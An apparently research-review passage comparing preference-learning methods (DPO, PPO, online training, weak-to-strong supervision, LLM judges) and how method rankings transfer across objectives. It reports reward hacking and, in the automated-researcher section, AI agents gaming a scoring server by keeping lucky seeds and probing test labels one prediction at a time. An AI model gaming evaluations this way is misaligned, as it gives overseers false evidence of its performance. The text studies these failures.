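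They also looked for harmful tails in 13 real reward models, using public data with 32 answers per prompt and five tasks with checkable answers. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all on programming, the top-ranked answers were worse than average. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness on programming peaked at two samples and then fell by 5.9 points by 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, it fell from the start, by 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 points, so a random program was more likely to be correct than the one ranked highest of 32.

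This is good evidence that reward errors can reverse the ranking of algorithms from one objective to another. The method was the same throughout and all five goals were measured exactly. Only the reward was learned, and it failed on one kind of task. A reward model's overall accuracy in ranking answers predicted the failures about as well as the measure of the tail did, so high average accuracy is somewhat reassuring, though the exploit example shows that it can mislead.

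Programs that check answers can have exploitable errors too. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed the tests in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and then ran a much larger set of tests on it. Some programs passed the first set and failed the second, and weaker models produced more of them. When there was a penalty for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free. For a weak model and a high penalty, it was zero.

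Stroebl and colleagues point out that nobody would have seen this problem if the same tests had served as both filter and benchmark. For the same reason, studies that use one exact score for both training and evaluation correctly show which method raises that score most, but not what happens to whatever the score leaves out. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a reward for answering questions about charts depended only on the format of the answer. It rose 4.7-fold during training, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

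### Whether judging is easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues found that online training beat offline training at summarizing Reddit posts. This advantage is hard to explain in theory. The reward model learns from the same comparisons that an offline method uses, so it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do. The new answers generated during online training add no information about preferences either, because the reward model labels them.

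The two procedures were kept as similar as possible. The reward model and the offline DPO model started from the same SFT model and trained on the same comparisons. For online DPO, the current model generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a training pair. Online DPO did better with the same optimizer, settings and number of training steps, and it could also improve a model already trained with offline DPO.

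Their explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognize than to write, so the comparisons can be enough to learn a fairly accurate reward model but not enough to determine the best way to write one.

One piece of evidence is that reward models much smaller than the model writing the summaries chose among its outputs about as well as reward models of the same size. Larger ones brought no clear improvement. One rival explanation is that online training won because extra samples make the optimization easier. In that case more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling their number barely changed the win rate.

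The explanation predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging. GPT-4o supplied the preferences and judged the results. Online training raised the win rate by only about 1 point.
- They replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the output in the same order. To predict this score, a reward model has to know roughly what the reference says, and a model that knows that can simply write it. Online training brought no improvement, although another round of offline training brought a slight one, so the score had not reached its ceiling.

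Online training led by 10 to 12 points on ordinary summaries, and its lead stayed about the same when the team used fewer human comparisons.

A researcher who compared online with offline training on ROUGE-L, an exact objective, would have found no difference and so missed a large one in the judged quality of the same kind of text. Lanchantin and colleagues did find the difference on checkable maths, which is just as exact. On this account, maths is a better guide to chat than ROUGE-L is because, in both maths and chat, an answer is easier to judge than to produce.

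However, both tests changed more than the difficulty of judging. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed set of comparisons covers them better, which also helps offline training. A reward model without access to the reference summary probably predicts ROUGE-L badly, so errors in the reward could explain the lack of improvement. In both tests, online training also started from a model already trained with offline DPO, whereas the lead of 10 to 12 points comes from runs that started from the SFT model. Either test could have contradicted the explanation and neither did, but the results don't rule out these other causes.

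Swamy and colleagues also predict that the advantage will grow on tasks that need longer planning, such as conversations with many turns, and will vanish with unlimited comparisons. The steady advantage on summaries suggests that the available data were far from enough to eliminate it.

### What the models can represent

The formula behind DPO assumes that the language model can give any answer any probability. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer changes others. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) ask which method wins when the language model, the reward model or both are too limited for the task.

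Let r\* be the true reward and π\* the ideal model, which maximizes average true reward minus the KL penalty. F is the set of rewards that the reward model can represent, and Π the set of behaviours that the language model can represent. V is the average true reward minus the KL penalty that a method achieves. With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, where RL stands for training on a learned reward:

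| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| r\* in F, π\* in Π | V(RL) = V(DPO) = V(π\*) |
| r\* in F, π\* not in Π | V(RL) ≥ V(DPO) |
| r\* not in F, π\* in Π | V(RL) ≤ V(DPO) = V(π\*) |
| Neither, and both models can represent the same rewards | V(RL) = V(DPO) |

RL and DPO tie if the language model and the reward model are both capable enough. If only the language model is too limited, RL does at least as well as DPO, because it optimizes the true reward and finds the best behaviour the language model can produce. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RL, because it doesn't use a reward model. If both models are too limited and one can represent more than the other, either method can win.

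Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example of how DPO fails when the language model is too limited. There are three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model starts with equal probabilities and has a single adjustable number, so that making A more likely makes B less likely. Almost all the comparisons are between A and C. Since people usually prefer A to C, DPO raises A, and B, the best answer, becomes less likely. With β at 2, the results are:

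| | Starting model | DPO | RL on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (reward 2) | 33% | 51% | 23% |
| Probability of B (reward 3) | 33% | 19% | 45% |
| Probability of C (reward 1) | 33% | 31% | 32% |
| Average reward | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.13 |

DPO makes the model worse here even with unlimited comparisons that follow the true rewards and a starting model that gives each answer often, so the cause cannot be scarce data or poor coverage. If most comparisons were between A and B instead, DPO would move the model in the right direction. Its ranking can therefore depend on which pairs are compared, even when the objective stays the same.

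Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction that gives each training answer an extra adjustable score, which absorbs the part of the reward that the language model cannot represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 39.3% with the correction, 27.1% with ordinary DPO and 25.4% before this training. This suggests the problem matters in real models, although the extra scores could have helped in some other way.

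The failure may also be harder to notice with DPO. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which both RL and DPO end up favouring an answer that people rejected. A developer using RL can trace this to too strong a penalty or an inaccurate reward model and correct it, but they argue that standard monitoring does not reveal it with DPO.

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, with a harmlessness classifier as the true reward. To limit the language model, they froze the first half of its layers. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. They compared RL with online DPO and repeated each run with three seeds:

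| Reward model | Language model | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | Half frozen | RL |
| Limited | Fully trained | Online DPO |
| Limited | Half frozen | Online DPO |

The winner changed even though the objective did not. A different objective may change the winner in the same way, by being harder for one of the two models to represent. But a different model size, a smaller reward model or a training method that uses less compute may also change the winner. Many comparisons of an exact objective with human preference also change one of these.

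Even when both models were capable enough, raising the scale of the reward from 0.4 to 4 gave RL a clear advantage over online DPO. The theory predicts this because online DPO's loss is a less accurate substitute for the true objective when rewards are large. A repetition count and a classifier's probability are both exact objectives, but their scales are very different, and that alone could produce different winners.

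"Online DPO" also has two meanings here. In the analysis by Shi and colleagues, the labels for fresh answers follow the true preferences, which with human judges would mean collecting new comparisons throughout training. In the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, a learned reward model labels the fresh answers. The second version depends on the quality of the reward model, as PPO does, so a result in favour of one version may not apply to the other.

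Limited data can have the same effect as a limited model. Shi and colleagues construct a task with answers of two tokens, in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, and ignoring constants,

error of the reward model ≈ k × log d / n

error of DPO ≥ d / n

Suppose 50 of 1,000 features matter, which is within the 4% to 8% that Shi and colleagues cite from an experiment with a real reward model. Then k × log d is about 345, and DPO would need roughly three times as many comparisons as a reward model to reach the same error. DPO needs more because it trains a language model, which writes one token at a time. The choice of the first token must account for everything that might follow, and this mixes the simple reward with the starting model's probabilities. A reward model only has to score the finished answer. This is a more precise form of the idea that judging an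 answer is easier than producing one.

On real data, Shi and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once for general preference and once for safety. In both cases, the reward model predicted preferences better than the DPO model when comparisons were scarce. Human comparisons are much scarcer than labels written by a program, so switching to human preferences can favour RL simply because the dataset is smaller.

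Shi and colleagues also use their theory to explain why DPO beat PPO on film-review sentiment. They say that PPO's reward model, based on GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data, was too weak. That may explain part of the result, but DPO also beat the version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. This is a sign that PPO optimized poorly, a possibility the theory excludes by assumption.

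### Predictions for four objectives

The table shows how each explanation applies to four objectives and summarizes the evidence. For repetition and sentiment, RL is assumed to train directly on the program's score.

| Objective | Errors in the reward | Judging and producing | What the models can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low repetition | More search never lowers the score. True by definition | Both are easy, so online training gains little. Untested | RL at least equals DPO. Untested |
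| Positive sentiment | More search never lowers the score. True by definition | Both are fairly easy, so online training gains little. Untested | RL at least equals DPO. Tested on film reviews, where DPO won |
| Gold reward model | Too much search on a proxy lowers the gold score. Confirmed | Online training wins. Tested, with support | RL wins if the proxy can imitate the gold model, and DPO may win if it cannot. Tested only on GPT-2 Large, with a classifier as the truth |
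| Human preference | Too much search lowers people's ratings. Confirmed in AlpacaFarm | Online training wins. Supported, but mainly by LLM judges | No fixed order, but RL gains when comparisons are scarce. Untested with human judges |

The predictions for repetition would be easy to test, but neither Xu, Lee and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues included PPO in their repetition experiments. If online and offline training tied on repetition but not on maths, that would support the idea that the difficulty of judging matters. This comparison would also avoid the changes in output length that complicate the two-word summaries.

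If people can recognize good answers more easily than they can write them, a method for learning human preferences should train on fresh answers scored by a reward model. But the harder it optimizes those scores, the more of the reward model's errors it will exploit. Together, these two explanations predict that an online method will win if it stops early enough but can lose if it runs too long. In AlpacaFarm, PPO beat the other methods with human judges, but its performance peaked early in training. A test that used only exactly measured objectives could have shown that PPO optimizes well, but it could not have shown when to stop training.

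## Training on weak supervision, from graded tasks to human preferences

The methods compared so far treat the annotator's labels as the best available guide to the goal. A second family of methods trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that the strong model will outperform the weaker one. Researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They have tried the same kinds of method on tasks with known answers and on human comparisons, so this work also provides a separate test of whether rankings transfer from one to the other.

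Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the problem at OpenAI in three steps. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels to make a weak supervisor. The supervisor then labelled new examples, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels with all their mistakes. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to show how well it could do. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

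PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that gets only 58% right has a PGR of −0.1, so it would have been better to use the supervisor itself.

### Classification, chess and human comparisons

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Two of their tasks had known answers: answering yes-or-no questions converted from 22 language datasets, and naming the best move in chess puzzles. In the third task, the student served as a reward model for ChatGPT, predicting which of two answers people had preferred.

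| Task | PGR from imitating the weak labels | Best method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | About 0.25 with the weakest supervisor and strongest student | Confidence loss | PGR rose to nearly 0.8 |
| Chess | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some pairs of similar size | Bootstrapping | PGR rose, especially for larger students |
| Human comparisons | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Generative fine-tuning | PGR rose by about 0.1 to 0.2 |

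The confidence loss lets the student overrule its supervisor. It replaces the weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 early in training. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, but the student predicts "yes". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training strengthens the student's prediction. Plain imitation would have pulled it towards 0.3.

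In bootstrapping, the weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels data for a still larger one, and so on up to the student. Generative fine-tuning is a step before training on the weak labels. It trains the student to reproduce all the answers in the comparison data, good and bad, without using the labels that show which ones people preferred.

Bootstrapping, the best method for chess, brought no improvement on human comparisons in preliminary tests and only small improvements on classification. Burns and colleagues tried generative fine-tuning only on the human comparisons, and the gains they report for the confidence loss are on classification. The study therefore shows that success on one task was a poor guide to success on another, but it does not rank all three methods on all three tasks.

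Burns and colleagues attribute the difference to how PGR changes with the size of the student. On chess, a given supervisor's PGR fell as the student grew, so several small steps recovered more than a single large one. On the other two tasks, PGR stayed level or rose, so bootstrapping had little to fix. The change from exact to fuzzy goals doesn't explain the difference, since chess and classification both have exact goals. Before choosing a method for a new task, a researcher could check whether PGR falls as the student grows.

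Bootstrapping beat plain imitation on chess but only matched it on human comparisons. A developer who chose it because of the chess results would have wasted some compute but ended up with an equally good reward model. If the ranking had reversed, the developer would have got a worse one.

### The confidence loss on preference data

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) compare plain imitation with the confidence loss for training reward models on weak labels, a comparison missing from the 2023 work. They used three preference datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The supervisors had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion, with models drawn from the Llama and Qwen families.

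Plain imitation gave the more accurate reward model in six of the twelve combinations of dataset and model family, and the confidence loss did in the other six. Plain imitation did better on all three helpfulness datasets with Llama, and the confidence loss did better on all three with Qwen. Several of the differences were less than a point. The confidence loss did not keep the large advantage it had on classification.

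The result may be due to the smaller size gap between student and supervisor rather than the change of goal. Burns and colleagues had found that the confidence loss helped most when the student was much larger than its supervisor, and that otherwise it could do slightly worse than plain imitation. The students in the 2026 study were only five to eight times as large as their supervisors. Separating the two explanations would require running the same pairs of models on classification.

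These experiments also show that PGR is unreliable when the ceiling model is barely more accurate than the weak supervisor. On one harmlessness dataset, the Qwen ceiling model was only about 0.08 percentage points more accurate than the supervisor, so a student that beat the supervisor by 1.23 points had a PGR of more than 15. We can learn little about the method from that value, and an average that included it would mostly reflect that one dataset.

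Here too, whether a ranking holds on a new dataset can depend on whether the methods are retrained on it or only their existing models are tested. Le and colleagues trained Llama students on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. The student trained by plain imitation beat the supervisor by 1.7 points, while the one trained with the confidence loss scored 2.1 points below it. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the order of the same two students reversed, with gains of 1.5 points for imitation and 8.1 for the confidence loss. But when the team trained new students on the Anthropic data, imitation led again, with a gain of 3.1 points against 2.2.

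### Agents that search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents invent methods and keep whatever raised PGR, whereas in the work described so far people chose a few methods and compared them. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, proposing ideas, training models and sharing their findings. A server that held the correct labels returned a PGR for each set of predictions. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion.

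The agents searched for methods on a chat preference task. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods on this task and reached a PGR of 0.23. In five days, the agents reached 0.97, so their student was almost as accurate as one trained on the correct labels. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The training comparisons record people's judgements about chat answers, and a program can count exactly how many of those judgements the student predicts correctly. The agents could therefore optimize the score as they would a repetition count. Burns and colleagues measured reward modelling in the same way. Neither study used the resulting reward models to train a chat model and then asked people about its answers, so a high PGR shows that a method predicts recorded preferences well, but not that the reward model would still match people's preferences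 when PPO or best-of-n optimizes against it.

The team then moved two of the agents' best methods to checking maths answers and checking code. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives the scores:

| Method | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method from the search | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below 0 |

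On code, the best method lost half of its score and some of its lead, but it was still about twice as good as the human-tuned baseline. The ranking did reverse for the second method, which beat the human-tuned methods on maths but did worse than the weak supervisor on code. According to Wen and colleagues, this method relies heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much worse for code than for maths.

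This transfer ran from preferences to exact tasks, the opposite of the usual direction. The researchers had avoided searching on maths and code because the agents found ways to score well there without learning from the supervisor. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some of these shortcuts also worked on the harder problems the team had set aside as a test. A search on these exact tasks could have produced a winning method that cannot be applied to chat, which has no most common answer to count and no program to run.

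### The production test

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original search. It estimates how far to trust each weak label:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several prompts and both orders of the answers.
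2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on pairs of this kind.
3. Combine the two opinions with Bayes' rule and train the student on the resulting probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the student's predictions, which should be better than the untrained model's.

Suppose the supervisor prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time on such pairs, while the strong model gives A a 20% chance of being better. The odds for A are 0.25 × (0.7/0.3), or 0.58, which is a probability of 37%, so the combined estimate favors the other answer. If the strong model instead gives A a 50% chance, the result is 70%, and the student learns only the supervisor's judgment.

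The second case is close to what happened in production. Sonnet's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct many labels, and the best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they asked the model too simply, by having it choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first.

So the method lost its measurable advantage, but there is no evidence that it did worse than a rival method. Anthropic notes that the team tried only one idea. Its account calls that idea the agents' most effective method, but the full report calls it one of the best and includes others that scored higher. The production test therefore does not show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have done.

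### What a search selects for

A winning score comes partly from qualities that would help on any similar task and partly from a good fit to this particular dataset, pair of models and scoring rule. Picking the highest score favors both equally. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed across methods, each with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 150 methods will score about 3.7 points above the average method. On average, half of that lead comes from fit, so on a new task the winner leads by only about 1.9 points.

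A method that researchers chose beforehand, for reasons unrelated to the testbed, has no such expected drop, because it is as likely to fit the testbed badly as well. The method that won the search may still be better on the new task, since 1.9 points is a real lead, but its score on the original task exaggerates that lead. Luck in scoring adds to the exaggeration, because the highest of many scores is likely to be partly luck. Comparisons of many DPO variants need a stricter significance threshold for the same reason.

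The agents could submit predictions without limit, so they used the test set to guide their search instead of to check its result. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Some agents worked out the correct labels of individual test examples by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped such tricks only if the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

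On code, the searched method fell from 0.97 to 0.47 while the best human-tuned score stayed near 0.23, as one would expect from selection. The same method kept almost all of its score on maths, which selection would not lead one to expect. Burns and colleagues protected their comparison better by tuning their methods on smaller models and eight of the 22 classification datasets, so GPT-4 and most of the datasets played no part in the tuning.

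### One benchmark or several

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) directly tested the effect of the testbed. Their agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, searched for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and obedience to instructions hidden in data (prompt injection). In the main experiments, each search had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For all ten faults, models trained with the winning methods beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark.

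The results were much less dependable when a search used a single benchmark. On the prompt-injection benchmark that had guided its search, one winner closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On three others, it closed 69.4% of the gap, closed 2.0%, and widened it by 11.9%. The team repeated the test on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals), running three searches with a different benchmark for each. Each search raised the score on its own benchmark, but on the benchmarks the searches had not used, the winners' average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

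Chen and colleagues also checked whether ranking higher in the search meant better behaviour in open-ended conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to provoke the fault in each trained model and rated the result from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Place in the search | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
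| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks clearly separated poor methods from average ones but barely separated average methods from the winner. On deception, the winner did no better than a method from the middle of the ranking. Four methods per fault are too few to show that the benefit of ranking higher levels off, as the researchers acknowledge, and a language model judged the results. Still, selection would produce this pattern, because the methods at the top of a long search are the most likely to owe their place to fitting the benchmarks or to luck.

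The same caution applies to the study's comparison with people. The agents' best method beat the best proposal from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers addressed. But the comparison used the benchmarks that had guided the agents' search. The agents also kept the best of roughly 150 attempts per fault, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

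Searches on measurable goals have also produced methods that transferred. In an early example, *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and Holt (2024) had a language model propose new loss functions based on the scores of earlier ones. They report that the best, a blend of a logistic and an exponential loss, also worked on held-out tasks.

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, searched for better losses using simulated robots whose true reward is known exactly. They repeatedly generated 256 variants of a loss, trained an agent with each, and moved the search towards the variants that earned more reward. The resulting losses outperformed existing methods on those tasks. The researchers found that these losses kept separating preferred from rejected behaviour long after the preferred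 behaviour had become more likely. They used this observation to design a new method for language models by hand, instead of reusing the formulas fitted to the robots, and it beat existing methods on an alignment task.

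## How much agreement to expect and how to test for it

The best algorithm for summarizing posts may not be the best for helpful dialogue, even though both tasks are judged by human preferences. Rankings on an exact objective should therefore be expected to predict rankings on a human-preference task only as well as rankings on another such task do. That baseline can be estimated.

### One fuzzy goal as a predictor of another

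The broadest evidence comes from *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google, 2025), which compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. (Its table of win rates has 18 rows.) The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and responding in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. For each task, training started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model specialized for that task, and a learned reward model of the same size supplied the reward. For summaries, the team also trained on a rule-based reward that combined ROUGE (word overlap with a reference summary) with a length penalty.

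Every algorithm had the same tuning budget. The team tried three values each for the learning rate, the weight of the KL term and one setting specific to the algorithm, which they chose after consulting its authors. They then used reward models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters to compare each algorithm's best model with the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table gives some of the win rates under the smaller reward model, with ranks among all 18 rows.

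| Method | Summaries | Rank | Dialogue | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 1= | 64% | 2 |
| IPO | 66% | 1= | 48% | 13 |
| GRPO | 65% | 3 | 63% | 3 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64% | 4 | 52% | 9= |
| DPO (online) | 62% | 5 | 67% | 1 |
| GPO | 61% | 6 | 46% | 14= |
| PPO | 54% | 10 | 57% | 6 |
| KTO | 52% | 12 | 56% | 7 |
| DQN | 32% | 18 | 36% | 18 |

Best-of-N cloning is a form of expert iteration. GPO generalizes DPO and IPO, and DQN was first developed to play video games.

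Over all 18 rows, the Spearman correlation between the two tasks is 0.65, or 0.71 with the larger judge. Even with this many methods, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 0.86 around 0.65. Much of the agreement comes from methods that did badly on both tasks. Among the nine best on summaries, the correlation is only 0.17. Some of that drop is expected from the narrower range, but the lower figure is still relevant because developers choose among the top methods.

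Methods with large gaps in win rate on summaries kept their order on dialogue more often than methods with small gaps. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points for a win rate and about 5 points for the difference between two. Of the 75 pairs of methods at least ten points apart on summaries, 64 kept their order on dialogue, ten reversed and one tied. Of the 75 pairs one to nine points apart, 52 kept their order. In all ten reversals of a large gap, the method that lost its lead was IPO, best-of-N cloning or GPO.

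Some of the disagreement is noise, and its effect can be estimated with

reliability = 1 − error variance / variance of the observed win rates

highest correlation to expect = √(reliability on task 1 × reliability on task 2)

The win rates have a variance of 89 on summaries and 73 on dialogue, and the choice of prompts contributes about 12 to each. The reliabilities are therefore 0.86 and 0.83, and the highest correlation to expect is 0.85. Even if every method were equally good at both tasks, a benchmark of this size would not show perfect agreement. (The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it is approximate for ranks, and it leaves out variation between training runs.)

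IPO's fall from 66% to 48% is 3.7 standard errors, too large to attribute to the choice of prompts, but it may still reflect tuning. The team used reward and ROUGE to pick the best runs, and they warn that some models got high rewards by repeating the same output. IPO's chosen dialogue run used ten times the learning rate of its summary run, although low rates generally worked best.

The eight offline methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned give a second indication of how much agreement to expect. Their ranking on chat has a correlation of 0.74 with their ranking on maths, but only 0.06 with their ranking on summaries. Maths, which has an exact goal, therefore predicted the chat ranking far better than summaries did, even though chat and summaries both have fuzzy goals. But the three tasks used different models, and the methods nearly tied on summaries, so their ranking there was mostly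 noise.

### What the rule-based reward adds

Spangher and colleagues report only evaluation curves and the best settings for the models trained on the rule-based reward. Without win rates for these models, we can't directly compare an exact objective with two fuzzy ones. They write that the win rates under the learned rewards are in "rough agreement with the ROUGE ordering", with best-of-N cloning, GRPO, REINFORCE with baseline, DPO and IPO among the leaders. But they also used ROUGE to help select the runs for the win-rate test, which may have produced some of this agreement.

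The list of best settings is more informative. For 16 algorithms, we can check whether the best combination of all three settings changed. On summaries, five of the 16 kept the same combination when the reward changed from rule-based to learned. Four kept it when the task changed from summaries to dialogue, with a learned reward for both. Replacing an exact, rule-based reward with a learned one therefore changed the best combination about as often as switching tasks with learned rewards. The list is not fully reliable, because some of its learning rates are not among the values the paper says the team tried.

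The rule-based results therefore support only the weak conclusion that the exact reward did not produce an obviously different group of top-ranked algorithms. The published figures are not enough to calculate how closely the rankings matched.

### Length as a hidden objective

An exact test and a fuzzy one can also agree merely because both reward the same superficial feature. Length is the best-studied example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B with PPO on three kinds of preference data: answers to general questions, dialogue, and answers to technical questions. They sorted the outputs into bins of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each bin, where length hardly varies. These gains made up 2% of the total increase in reward on general questions, 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions, and the rest came from longer answers.

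They then replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5 and an answer of 156 earns 1, whatever the answers contain. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges compared the resulting models with the SFT model on 500 prompts per task:

| Method | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
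| PPO, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO, length reward only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. The length formula is an exact objective that contains no information about what people want, but training on it improved the win rate as much as training on a reward model did. A method that lengthens answers efficiently could therefore win on both an exact objective and a judged one without being better at learning preferences.

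But the judges responded to more than length. On dialogue, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 117 tokens and won 52% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on length averaged only 98 tokens and won 64%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding, so the model had to add descriptive content to make its answers longer.

Many evaluations now correct win rates for length, but correcting one bias can create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward penalty for every token, running four random seeds at each of three penalty levels. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the models also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's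 level.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of existing answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, so researchers have to examine what the trained model writes. A comparison of alignment algorithms should therefore report length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) for every method, along with its win rate.

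### How far judges can stand in for people

AlpacaFarm's simulated judges agreed with the human majority on only 65% of single comparisons, but their ranking of systems had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. Later judges have agreed with people about as often on single comparisons but much less on rankings. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users submitted their own data and questions, two AI agents each wrote a full analysis, and the users voted without knowing which model had written which report. Three current LLM judges agreed with the votes on 66% to 67% of 500 pairs, but their rankings of the 12 models correlated with the human ranking at only 0.46, 0.54 and 0.64.

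With 500 pairs, each model appears only about 83 times, so noise may lower these numbers. But the judges and users also valued different things. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, and the judges 56.7% on average. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, and users chose it in 40.5%. Unlike random noise, such differences in taste do not average out over many prompts.

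The users may have been wrong. If the judges assessed correctness accurately, many users preferred a weaker analysis with better charts. A developer has to decide whether to aim for what users choose or what would serve them best, because methods may rank differently on the two.

*PolyAlign* (2026) directly tests whether LLM judges recover the human order of alignment methods. The judges generally rated two supervised methods above DPO, but they disagreed about another method, HDPO. A Llama judge placed it close to the supervised methods, while a Qwen judge scored it much lower on usefulness. With only one of these judges, the paper's conclusion about HDPO would have depended on which one it used.

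Agreement among LLM judges doesn't show that they agree with people. The two judges in the Google benchmark ranked the methods almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98 on summaries, but both were Gemma models and could share the same faults. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares 42 LLM judges with people. Even the best of those trained for the task had a correlation with human scores far below 0.474, the level of agreement between human raters.

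Judges can also misstate the size of a gap. The Google team estimated that their judge was right 70% of the time. If its errors were random,

observed lead over 50% = (2 × 0.7 − 1) × true lead = 0.4 × true lead

so a method with a true win rate of 60% would score only 54%. Elsewhere a judge exaggerated. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an LLM judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with a person's, but it reported a gap 2.8 times as large between raw and improved code. That comparison had one human rater and 20 pairs. If such exaggeration is common, a researcher who plans a human study from a judge's results will make it far too small, since a gap 2.8 times smaller takes about eight times as many comparisons to detect.

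Other results are more favourable to LLM judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 of them and found that 27 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Its human raters were unusually consistent, with a kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared arguments, and any two agreed only 56% of the time. The LLM judge matched the majority 72% of the time, so a judge can predict the majority fairly well even when individuals disagree.

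When people barely agree, though, the majority may not reflect a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people without an opinion may still produce an answer on the spot, and that agreeing with such answers does not validate a judge. It recommends testing whether people's choices change when the question is framed differently.

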